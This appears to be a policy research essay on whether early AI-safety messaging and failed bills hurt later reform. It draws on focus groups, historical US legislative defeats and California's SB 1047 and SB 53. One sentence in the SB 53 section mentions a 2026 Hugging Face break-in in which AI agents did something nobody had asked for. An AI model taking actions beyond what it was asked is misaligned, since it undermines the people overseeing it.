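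The change fits Grace and Young's finding that expert opinion persuades poorly, but Engagious can't show that the incident caused it, because focus groups are small and nobody assigned participants at random to the old or new script. The August script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have made the audience more receptive, as could differences between the participants in each round.

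Participants in the July groups supported all six proposed policies, including government testing and a switch to turn off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as a general idea but were more receptive to particular measures. The warning about catastrophe, though unconvincing, evidently did not make these policies unpopular, but no group heard a script without the warning, so it is unclear whether support would otherwise have been higher.

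Results from these groups suggest that an extinction-framed message may persuade fewer people before a vivid incident than after one. That is a reason to expect less from an early campaign, but it isn't evidence that the campaign does damage. Researchers could test for damage by adapting the experiment outlined for the takeover story, with the July script as the first message and the August script as the second.

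### What these tests leave out

Most of these studies measured people's reactions soon after a single message, and any gain or loss recorded then may disappear within weeks. Real audiences hear about extinction repeatedly from newspapers, films and campaigners. A study that uses one set of headlines can't show whether repeated warnings make the danger more familiar and believable or make people tired of hearing about it.

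Researchers have done little serious testing of opposing messages. Engagious tried an optimistic script about AI, but participants didn't believe its claims about health and food production or that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. An experienced lobbyist would choose better arguments. Some conservative men in the groups raised one without prompting when they said that American rules would do nothing to restrain China. A useful experiment would assign some people to hear both the best available warning and the best available reply, and others to hear only one of them.

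None of the studies described here tested legislators or their aides, whose opinions matter most to a bill. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. This is good evidence that the argument doesn't put off every politician, but poor evidence about its average effect, because the post doesn't report how many the team approached or whether any became less willing to listen.

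Recruitment would again be a problem. With about 90 aides in each of two groups, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 50% to 30%, but would probably miss a fall of 5 or 10 points, which could still decide a close vote.

The studies also provide very little evidence about trust in the messenger. Johanna's measure of credibility comes closest, but it covers the article rather than the person or group behind it. Researchers could detect a loss of trust by naming the group behind a message and showing the same participants a second message from that group a few months later. Such experiments need not be expensive with the general public. Social Change Lab budgeted about $13,000 to recruit participants for its planned message tests in Britain and the United States.

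## How defeated reforms delayed later ones in the United States

After President Bill Clinton's health plan collapsed in 1994, Congress took more than fifteen years to pass a comparable law. After a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions failed in 2010, the wait was twelve years. These gaps are consistent with the view that failed attempts hurt later ones, but it is much harder to show that the defeats caused the delays, partly because researchers probably can't run experiments on failed bills.

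### How a defeat can hold up the next attempt

Opponents of a bill hire staff, find donors and form alliances to defeat it, and they can keep all of these after they win. For example, a fund that AI companies set up to defeat one bill can pay for advertisements against the next. Some politicians who backed the bill may lose their seats, which leaves it with fewer supporters and frightens those who remain. Party leaders have limited time for debate, so they turn to bills that can pass. The bill's supporters may also blame each other for the defeat, and then they have to rebuild their coalition before trying again.

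In *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik (2022) uses "backlash" for any widely noticed resistance to an actual or attempted policy change, which is closer to countermobilisation than to a fall in public support. Opponents need a motive and the means to act on it. A proposal gives them a motive if it puts heavy costs on a few people, threatens arrangements that people are attached to, seems to reward the undeserving or ignores what voters care about. Patashnik (2023), in *Countermobilization*, also blames reformers who overreach. A licensing rule for AI developers would put its costs on a few companies that have plenty of money to fight it.

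Patashnik tried to measure how common such resistance has become by coding 1,932 New York Times articles from 1960 to 2019 that mentioned a backlash over domestic policy. In the 1960s most of them concerned civil rights. By the 2010s they also covered health care, trade and immigration. He attributes this change partly to polarisation, since each party now gains by fighting whatever the other proposes. The count is only a rough guide because it also depends on how readily journalists use the word "backlash".

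The theory gives less support for waiting than it might seem to, because many of Patashnik's examples are policies that governments adopted. An adopted policy keeps burdening its opponents, which gives them a continuing reason to organise. Once a bill is defeated, its opponents face no such burden, and their donors may lose interest. Patashnik also points out that uncertainty about who will hold power next encourages the losers of a policy battle to keep fighting, which applies to the supporters of a defeated bill too.

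### Health insurance after Clinton

Clinton presented his health plan to Congress in September 1993. It would have made employers pay most of the cost of their workers' insurance and limited how fast premiums could rise. *What Happened to Americans' Support for the Clinton Health Plan?* (1995) reports that public support fell from 71% to 43% within twelve months. The Senate's Democratic leader abandoned the plan in September 1994, before either chamber had voted on it. In November the Democrats lost 54 seats in the House and control of both chambers.

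People who took part disagreed about why Clinton's health plan was defeated. Starr (1995) wrote *What Happened to Health Care Reform?* after working on the plan and seeing it go from euphoria to defeat in a year. The political scientist Theda Skocpol stressed the budget rules that had pushed the administration towards strict regulation. Reviewing her book, Starr (1997) replied that the rules had this effect only because Clinton had already chosen such generous benefits. A 1995 column in Health Progress, drawing on a symposium about the defeat, concluded that no single factor explained it.

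The fight over Clinton's plan left the opposition stronger. According to *Opportunity Lost*, a book review, the Republican Newt Gingrich helped organise a coalition of businesses and members of Congress that defeated the plan and then drove the Contract with America, the party's 1994 election programme. But long before Clinton launched the plan, Gingrich had told the journalists who wrote one of the reviewed books that he would not let any reform through. He might have built the same coalition against a later or more modest bill.

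Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in March 2010, fifteen and a half years after the Clinton plan to insure everyone failed. In 1997 a Republican Congress created the Children's Health Insurance Program, which pays states to insure children whose families earn too much for Medicaid, the program for the poor. Its leading Senate sponsors were Ted Kennedy, a Democrat, and Orrin Hatch, a Republican. The defeat of the Clinton plan therefore did not stop Congress from enacting part of the plan's goal within three years.

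Reformers also applied lessons from the defeat. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) gives the example of the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost. In 1993–94 the office described some of the plan's savings measures as taxes, which scared off moderate Democrats. Before the next attempt, its new director, Peter Orszag, worked out in detail how the office would assess health bills. Reformers had also lacked support outside Washington, so unions and community groups formed Health Care for America Now, which raised $47 million and organised in dozens of states. The group wanted a government insurance plan that people could choose instead of a private one. When Congress dropped that idea, the group kept pressing Democrats to pass the rest.

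Reformers also treated industry differently in 2009. Insurers had paid for well-known television advertisements against Clinton's plan. In 2009 the drug companies agreed to contribute about $80 billion in savings over ten years, and then paid for advertisements in favour of reform. The Senate passed the bill by 60 votes to 39, and the House by 219 to 212. With margins that small, any of these changes may have been decisive. It would have been hard to learn from research alone that an accountant's choice of words could lose moderate votes, so the earlier failure taught reformers something useful, though they had to wait until 2009 to use it.

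### From Truman's plan to Medicare

*The Time Is Never Ripe* (Skocpol, 1995) discusses the repeated defeat of national health insurance during the twentieth century. President Harry Truman proposed it in 1945. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, ran an expensive campaign against "socialised medicine", and the plan never came to a vote in either chamber of Congress.

Around 1951, some of Truman's officials turned to a smaller proposal, hospital insurance for retired people. The Senate rejected a version of it by 52 votes to 48 in 1962. In 1964, Lyndon Johnson won the presidency by a landslide and Democrats won large majorities in Congress. Johnson signed Medicare into law in July 1965.

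The American Prospect's *Abandoned Surgery* notes that the main business lobbies opposed Truman's plan and still opposed Medicare twenty years later. Reformers won Medicare because they asked for less and had far more votes. The defeat of Truman's plan may have shown them which part of it could pass, but they needed an election to get the votes.

### Climate after 2010

The Waxman-Markey bill would have set a falling limit on greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit, a system known as cap and trade. The House passed it in June 2009 by 219 to 212. Forty-four Democrats voted against it, many from places that relied on coal or oil, and it passed only because eight Republicans voted for it. That summer, protesters from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, confronted the bill's supporters at public meetings. In July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader dropped the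 effort because no version could get the 60 votes needed to end debate.

Skocpol thinks the collapse of cap and trade did lasting harm. She calls it "a watershed not an interruption" and says the attempt did much to mobilise fierce enemies and increase their political power. In November 2010 the Democrats lost the House. Many of the new Republican members refused to bargain over emissions at all, and hardliners tried to strip the Environmental Protection Agency of its power to regulate greenhouse gases. Mitt Romney had shown some openness to cap and trade as governor of Massachusetts, but while seeking the 2012 presidential nomination he questioned whether people were warming the planet.

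Environmentalists had other explanations. Some told Skocpol that the recession had made the law impossible, while others blamed President Barack Obama for putting health care first. She answers that health reform succeeded in the same recession and under the same president. Its supporters had also complained about Obama, in almost the same words as the environmentalists. This suggests that allies often quarrel whether they win or lose, and that their quarrels may not delay the next attempt much.

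In her view, the important difference was that health reform could pass with Democratic votes alone, while the climate bill also needed Republican votes. The climate bill's backers expected business to win those votes. More than two dozen chief executives had joined the leaders of large environmental groups to negotiate a plan in advance, but the bill still did not get the Republican support it needed. Bargaining with industry therefore does not fully explain why health reform passed.

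There is good evidence that opposition was growing before the bill existed. WGBH's *Will the Grass Be Greener in Obama's Second Term?* (2013) reports Skocpol's finding that as early as 2006 the Republican Party had a plan to discourage its politicians from compromising on cap and trade. She also describes how Fox News began attacking climate science after a major United Nations report. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) says those attacks coincided with a change in Republican voters' views, though it does not claim they caused it. Skocpol says the bill's failure both reflected and deepened an imbalance of power. Her evidence that it reflected one is stronger, because the later hardening of opposition could have been part of an existing trend.

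The Senate had already rejected cap-and-trade bills by 55 votes to 43 in 2003 and 60 to 38 in 2005, and a third fell well short of 60 votes in 2008. These defeats did not stop the House from passing Waxman-Markey, but they may have done harm by making environmentalists too confident, since supporters saw each attempt as practice for the real one. None of these bills had much chance of becoming law while George W. Bush was president, so opponents had little reason to fight as hard as they would in 2009, and supporters could not tell from these votes how much support would survive that fight.

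In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, with about $370 billion for energy and climate. The act paid companies and households to choose cleaner energy, rather than capping emissions. The deciding negotiator was Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who had fired a rifle at a copy of the cap-and-trade bill in a 2010 campaign advertisement. The switch to subsidies made sense under Patashnik's theory, because subsidies impose no obvious loss on a particular group. Democrats used a budget procedure that needed only a simple majority, and the Senate passed the bill 51 to 50 with no Republican support. In 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of the subsidies early.

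### Immigration in 2007 and 2013

President Bush supported a 2007 bill that combined tighter border enforcement with a path to legal status for about 12 million people living in the country illegally. Talk radio hosts called it an amnesty, and so many people phoned the Senate that its switchboard broke down. Some liberals and unions also disliked its temporary worker programme. On 28 June only 46 senators voted to end debate, 14 fewer than the bill needed.

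A similar bill did better in the Senate in June 2013, passing by 68 votes to 32. This suggests that the earlier defeat had not spoiled the next attempt. Before the new bill was introduced, the main union federation and the US Chamber of Commerce had negotiated a compromise on temporary workers. Every Democrat voted for the bill, and 20 of the 22 votes gained since the earlier bill came from Democrats and the independents allied with them. The number of Republicans in favour rose only from 12 to 14.

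The Republican-controlled House never voted on the 2013 bill. In June 2014 Eric Cantor, the second most senior Republican there, lost his primary to a challenger who accused him of supporting amnesty. Later that month the Speaker told Obama that the House would not take up reform that year. Fear of losing a seat can stop a bill even when the evidence for the danger is mixed, as it was here. Senator Lindsey Graham, who had helped write the 2013 bill, won his Republican primary in South Carolina on the same night that Cantor lost.

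Congress has passed no comprehensive immigration law since the 2007 bill failed. The opponents who mobilised against that bill probably helped make House Republicans afraid to act. But Congress had passed the last comparable law in 1986, so it had already gone 21 years without one by then.

### The consumer agency that never came

Consumer advocates, led by Ralph Nader, spent much of the 1970s asking Congress for an agency that would speak for consumers before other federal agencies and in court. The House passed bills to create it by 344 votes to 44 in 1971, 293 to 94 in 1974 and 208 to 199 in 1975. Senate opponents blocked the earlier bills, and President Gerald Ford threatened to veto the 1975 bill. Jimmy Carter, who supported the agency, became president in 1977, but the House rejected it in February 1978 by 227 votes to 189.

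This case fits the argument for waiting better than any other here, because support fell every time the House voted. Over those years, large companies had built new lobbying organisations, including the Business Roundtable, founded in 1972. A few months after Nader's bill was defeated, business groups helped defeat a labour law bill, and in 1980 they persuaded Congress to restrict the Federal Trade Commission, which already protected consumers. Other reform groups therefore faced opponents who had gained strength and experience in the fight over Nader's bill.

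Those opponents also had reasons to organise besides the failed bill. Patashnik traces the mobilisation of business to the growth of the federal government's role, and Congress had passed major environmental and safety laws in the early 1970s. Those laws cost companies money every year, while the consumer agency was only a proposal. Much of the opposition that seems to have resulted from the bill's failure may therefore have been a response to laws that had already passed.

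In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau covers only financial products and writes and enforces its own rules, whereas Nader's agency would mainly have argued the consumer's side before other regulators. Congress has never created the agency Nader wanted, and even if the bureau counts as a comparable reform, it came 32 years after Nader's proposal was defeated.

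### Did the defeats cause the delays?

Democrats supplied most of the support for each of these reforms, so the table shows when they next regained the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

| Defeated reform | Next comparable law | Gap | Democrats' next return to full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truman's health plan, abandoned around 1950 | Medicare, July 1965 | About 15 years | January 1961 |
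| Consumer agency, February 1978 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, July 2010 | 32 years | January 1993, then January 2009 |
| Clinton's health plan, September 1994 | Affordable Care Act, March 2010 | 15½ years | January 2009 |
| Waxman-Markey, July 2010 | Inflation Reduction Act, August 2022 | 12 years | January 2021 |
| Immigration bill, June 2014 | None | 12 years so far | January 2021 |

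The Affordable Care Act passed 14 months after Democrats regained full control, and the Inflation Reduction Act after 19 months. For both laws, Democrats lacked full control during most of the delay. Divided government explains much less of the consumer agency's history, since Democrats kept full control for almost three years after the 1978 vote and had it again in 1993–94. Immigration reform also failed to pass in 2021–22, but it would have needed Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate.

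However, a failed bill may help put its supporters out of power. If the Clinton plan made Democrats lose their majority in 1994, its option cost includes the years they went without control. This is possible, but the plan's effect is hard to separate from that of voters' other complaints that year. Passing a bill may be just as dangerous for its supporters. Democrats lost the House in November 2010 after passing a health law and failing to pass a climate law, and the Tea Party had protested against both.

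Whether the defeat of Clinton's plan delayed later reform depends on what would have happened if he had held it back. If Democrats would have lost Congress in 1994 anyway, reformers who spent 1993 studying the problem would also have had to wait until 2009, without the lessons of a real fight. In the two-period model, the chance of a timely second opportunity is low in this case, so a failed attempt does little damage to later prospects. If the plan did cause the loss, waiting might have preserved a chance in 1995 or 1996. Nobody can observe whether Democrats would have kept Congress without the plan.

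Long gaps are also normal for difficult reforms. If a reform has a 10% chance of passing in each two-year Congress, regardless of earlier defeats, there is a 53% chance that it will fail to pass in six Congresses in a row, or twelve years. To show that a defeat did harm, someone would have to show that the chance of passing fell afterward, which a single case cannot do.

These cases are also famous partly because the gaps were long. President George H. W. Bush vetoed bills for family and medical leave in 1990 and 1992, and Clinton signed one in February 1993. Few people remember it as a failed reform. A list of memorable defeats will leave out many like this one and so exaggerate the usual delay. It will also leave out proposals that vanished unnoticed. In *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals*, Burstein, Bauldry and Froese (2005) criticised other researchers for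 relying on biased samples of bills. They drew a random sample of 60 proposals from 1989–90 and found that most stayed on the agenda only briefly.

### Do bills do worse the second time?

Larger samples avoid some of these problems. *The Legislative Recycling Bin* (González-Aller 2018) studied 105,636 bills introduced in the House between 1979 and 2015. González-Aller counted a bill as repeated if the same member had already introduced one with the same title. Repeated bills were less likely to get out of committee, pass the House and become law, even after she controlled for factors such as the sponsor's seniority and party. Her estimate implies that each repeat lowered a bill's odds of passing the House by about 16%. For a bill with a 10% chance of passing, which was roughly the average, one repeat would lower that chance to 8.6%.

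That drop is small, and sorting could explain all of it, just as groups that lost an early fight may do worse later only because more of them face hostile legislatures. If one bill in five has a 40% chance of passing and the rest have a 2.5% chance, 10% will pass the first time. If sponsors reintroduce every bill that failed, only 7.5% of those will pass, even though failing did not lower any bill's chances. González-Aller controls for a bill's importance and number of cosponsors, but these cannot fully capture how hard it was to pass.

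Another kind of selection works in the opposite direction, because members reintroduce only some failed bills. *Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House*, a 2025 preprint, used the text of bills from 2003 to 2023 to identify reintroduced bills, and found that members preferred to reintroduce those with more cosponsors. Reintroduced bills are therefore stronger than the average failed bill, which should make failure look less harmful than it is. Nobody has shown which of the two biases is larger.

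Results also depend on what counts as success. The Alligator's *Why do Florida lawmakers retry bills they know won't pass?* (2026) quotes the political scientist Alan Wiseman, who studied the House from 1973 to 2008. He found that members who kept introducing similar bills were more likely to see parts of them eventually advance, often inside larger bills, as they built coalitions and colleagues became familiar with the subject. A study that tracks bills by title will miss this. In an extreme example from LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, the bill that became the 900-page Affordable Care Act began as seven pages on mortgage assistance for service personnel, so its title history doesn't show the health proposals that ended up inside it.

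*How long do policy changes matter?*, by the economist Zach Groff, compares more than 800 policies that voters narrowly passed or narrowly rejected in state referendums since 1900. Because luck largely decides such close votes, the two groups should otherwise be similar. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that were rejected. When a rejected policy was later adopted, it was usually within the first few decades.

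The study shows that losing is much worse than winning, but Groff did not test whether losing is worse than not trying, which is what advocates deciding whether to wait need to know. He found no evidence that people changed their minds in response to a policy. The best explanation for the lasting difference between winning and losing was that people stopped thinking about the issue after the vote. A proposal can therefore disappear for decades without its backers losing any trust or its opponents building anything. Groff also found that policies that fail in Congress often pass later in a weaker form, as children's health insurance did in 1997.

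*The Deaths of Ideas in Congress* (Gelman, 2024) found that proposals disappeared more often when their sponsors left Congress. Members did not drop proposals more often when policy windows closed, which suggests that attention is not all that matters. Lost seats are therefore the best-supported explanation of how defeat delays later reforms, although members also retire or lose for reasons unrelated to any bill. For a group whose bill has just failed, having only one legislator willing to reintroduce it may be a greater risk than the defeat itself.

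## California's SB 1047: the veto and what followed

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the best-known AI safety bill to fail, in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September that year, and exactly a year later he signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. The two bills had the same author and went to the same governor, so they are easier to compare than the health and climate bills, whose successors came more than a decade later under a different president. But SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, and between the veto and the signing AI investors and executives launched a political fund that soon raised more than $100 million. The case can therefore be cited both for and against the view that early failures do lasting harm.

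### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. In their Carnegie Endowment for International Peace commentary, *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Kohler and Klaus (2024) placed such models just beyond GPT-4 and its rivals. Anyone who spent more than $10 million further training a covered model could also become responsible for the result.

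The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on the same scale from an AI model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

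SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it from theft, build a way to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol explaining how it would test the model and when it would shut it down. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to run the tests and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. The bill would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer every year. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who could be training covered models, and a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved yearly updates to the computing threshold.

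If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could seek up to 10% of the model's computing cost, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For the smallest covered model, those limits were $10 million and $30 million.

Earlier drafts were stricter. A developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it reasonably believed that its model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner in *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The first version also included penalties for perjury. Legislators amended the bill ten times, and the final text required developers to take "reasonable care", a standard that courts already apply to ordinary products.

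### Supporters, opponents and votes

Three groups sponsored the bill, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth group Encode Justice were mainly concerned with AI's dangers. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, wanted a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, which the bill included as CalCompute. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, supported the bill. So did Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

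OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, AI trade groups and former US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, wrote that the bill's "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Her objection did not apply to the final text, which required a shutdown capability only for copies the developer controlled. But a developer that published a model still had to take reasonable care that other people's modified copies would not cause critical harm. That is hard to promise for software anyone can change, so open-source developers had a legitimate objection even after the amendments.

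Opposition to SB 1047 grew as the bill moved through the legislature, as shown in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a copy of the official bill history. In April and May 2024, three Senate committees approved the bill with no votes against, and the Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1. Assembly committees then approved it by 8 to 0, 9 to 1 and 11 to 3. The Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9.

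Votes against the bill in the Senate rose from 1 to 9 during the months when Wiener was weakening it. We would expect this if lobbying had mobilised opponents faster than concessions satisfied them. However, support fell by only two votes, so many of the new opponents may have been senators who hadn't voted in May and paid attention to the bill only when it was about to become law.

Most Californians seem to have supported the bill. Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, reported that they favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose neutral wording had been agreed by people from both sides. The blog's account of the bill was written with help from anonymous supporters.

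### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also said the bill ignored whether a company was using its model in a high-risk setting, and would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

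Supporters did not believe Newsom's claim that he had vetoed the bill for being too lenient, and thezvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* ridiculed it. Alexander knew of nobody who opposed the bill for failing to restrict small models, and he suspected that donors had mattered more. Ron Conway, an investor who had donated $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021, apparently lobbied against the bill. This gives Newsom a possible motive but doesn't prove that he acted on it.

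A year later, Newsom signed SB 53. Like SB 1047, it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and ignores the setting in which a company uses them. His stated objection to size thresholds therefore can't have been decisive by itself. The burden on developers, which SB 53 greatly reduced, probably mattered more to him than his veto message suggests.

Nothing in Newsom's veto message suggests that the bill had discredited its backers. He praised their intentions, disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He might have written this only to soften the veto, but it publicly committed him to doing something, which made a second veto more awkward.

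### The damage that critics expected

Kohler and Klaus described a bitter debate in which opponents said the bill rested on "alarmist fantasies". People who regret SB 1047 cite this label, the alliance of companies, investors and open-source developers that formed against the bill, and the public disagreements between famous researchers. Leicht similarly complains that any aide can look up which side an expert took on SB 1047.

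Researchers were divided before SB 1047. In 2023, Hinton and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed publicly about the risk of extinction from AI. The bill gave researchers a specific text to fight over, but this did not stop them from working on the next bill. On the day of the veto, Newsom asked Li, one of SB 1047's most effective critics, to help lead a group advising the state on AI rules. Wiener used the group's report when he wrote the main part of SB 53.

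The doomsday label did not end Wiener's career either. He won a seat in the US House of Representatives in November 2026. But San Francisco is one of the safest Democratic cities in the country, so his victory is weak evidence of how the label would affect a Republican in Texas. No poll appears to have measured legislators' trust in the bill's sponsors before and after the veto, so claims of reputational damage rest on testimony.

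### Leading the Future

The most serious consequence critics attribute to the bill is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections) launched in August 2025. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), it raised $125 million by the end of that year from donors including Andreessen Horowitz, Conway, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Its total had passed $140 million by 2026, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* (2026). One affiliate supports Democrats, another Republicans, and a nonprofit arm runs advertisements without having to name its donors.

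Supporters of regulation built a rival network called Public First. Anthropic contributed half of the $80 million the network had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The table uses early figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), and two races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided at that point.

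| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's 85% success rate partly reflects how many of its candidates were running in safe seats. Its riskier bets mostly failed. Two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, and both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly in general elections. The results therefore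 can't show how much either network's money achieved.

Its best-known victory was the defeat of Bores, the New York legislator behind that state's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs", but Public First spent almost twice as much to help him, so a lack of money on his side does not explain the loss. The defeat may still frighten other legislators if they hear that an AI bill could bring $8 million of attacks but not that the other side spent more.

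It is unclear whether the donors would have organized without SB 1047, but some had ties to the campaign against it. Andreessen Horowitz and Conway opposed the bill, as did Brockman's company. The campaign gave them a common opponent and showed them that a state legislature could pass, by three to one, a bill they hated.

The rest of the evidence suggests that Leading the Future was a response to state regulation in general. It appeared 11 months after the veto, when its donors had already won the fight over SB 1047. By then legislators in all 50 states had introduced AI bills, New York's legislature had passed one, and the US Senate had just refused to block state AI laws. The network says it wants a single national framework in place of these laws, and it repeated this aim in a Fox News article on its spending, *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early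 wins*. It also copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose former spokesman helps to run it. Fairshake had shown in 2024 that this kind of spending could intimidate Congress, and AI companies would have noticed its success whether or not California had passed a bill.

The network's main target was Bores rather than Wiener, which also suggests that it was not formed mainly to punish people for SB 1047. Wiener was a poor target, though, since attacks by billionaires might have helped him in San Francisco. SB 1047 probably made some donors more willing to give and easier to organise, but there is no good evidence that they would have given nothing without it.

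### The laws that followed

Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, led Newsom's advisory group. Its final report, in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about safety, that the state collect reports of serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also favoured outside assessment of AI models. Wiener had introduced SB 53 early that year with only the CalCompute and whistleblower provisions from SB 1047. In July he added duties based on the report. That version would have required independent audits from 2030, but he removed this requirement in September, shortly before the legislature passed the bill.

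The table compares SB 53 with the bill that Newsom vetoed.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations and costing over $100 million | Same computing threshold with no minimum cost; stricter duties for companies with revenue over $500 million | Mostly |
| Testing | Test before release and keep records that let outsiders repeat the tests | Large developers publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risk and summarise the results | Partly |
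| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; no release if the risk is unreasonable; penalties of up to 10% of computing costs, then 30%, if a violation causes harm or imminent danger | No such duty or ban; up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own published framework | Mostly lost |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down every copy it controls | None | Lost |
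| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None, but large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Lost |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Partly |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees whose work includes assessing or managing critical safety risks | Partly |
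| Computing providers | Must identify customers who could train covered models and be able to cut them off | None | Lost |

The difference in penalties grows with the size of the model. For a developer that spends $1 billion on computing and then breaks the law in a way that endangers the public, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of $100 million, while SB 53 allows $1 million.

The two laws also define incidents differently. SB 1047 would have required a report of any theft of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Under SB 53, a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, when AI agents did something nobody had asked for but injured nobody, would also have fitted SB 1047's definition more easily. SB 53 does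 add one useful requirement, that large developers regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

Removing the duty of care did less damage than the table might suggest. As Kohler and Klaus pointed out, ordinary tort law already lets people sue a company whose carelessness harms them, and SB 1047 would mostly have clarified what care means for an AI developer. The bill would have added more by letting the state act before anyone was hurt, for instance by asking a court to stop the release of a model whose developer had refused to test it, a power California still lacks.

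New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The final law kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, created an office to oversee developers and set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect in January 2027.

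In July 2026, Illinois adopted an audit requirement in SB 315, less than two years after Newsom vetoed one in California and less than a year after Wiener gave up on another there. The veto therefore did not make audits politically impossible everywhere, though it may have helped keep them out of California's law.

SB 53 has the closest connection to SB 1047, followed by New York's law and then Illinois's. SB 53 has the same author, reuses parts of the earlier bill's text and draws on the work of a group that Newsom set up because of the veto. New York's legislators borrowed ideas from California but also had their own reasons to act, and Illinois had two existing laws to build on. Timing alone is not enough to credit SB 1047 with all three laws, since the same reasoning would also blame it for Leading the Future.

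### Two explanations of the defeat

Alexander's account and the Carnegie commentary agree that SB 1047 was a serious bill but draw different lessons from it. In Alexander's account, supporters made repeated concessions while companies ignored the changes and kept predicting disaster. The bill's opponents had spent decades gaining political influence, and the AI safety movement had barely existed that long, so Alexander thinks the movement needs stronger allies. Alexander was pleased that socialist magazines had covered the bill fairly, apparently because its backers had shown they would stand up to big technology companies. Some supporters warned the industry that the next bill would be far harsher.

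Kohler and Klaus put more weight on the bill's text. They thought the bill had attracted so much hostility partly because its first version contained perjury penalties, which it arguably did not need, and unfamiliar language that could have affected open-source developers. They wanted future bills to keep combining freedom for companies with mandatory disclosure and outside checks. They also wanted opponents to explain how likely and how severe they think the harms are, and supporters to admit how much development they are willing to restrict.

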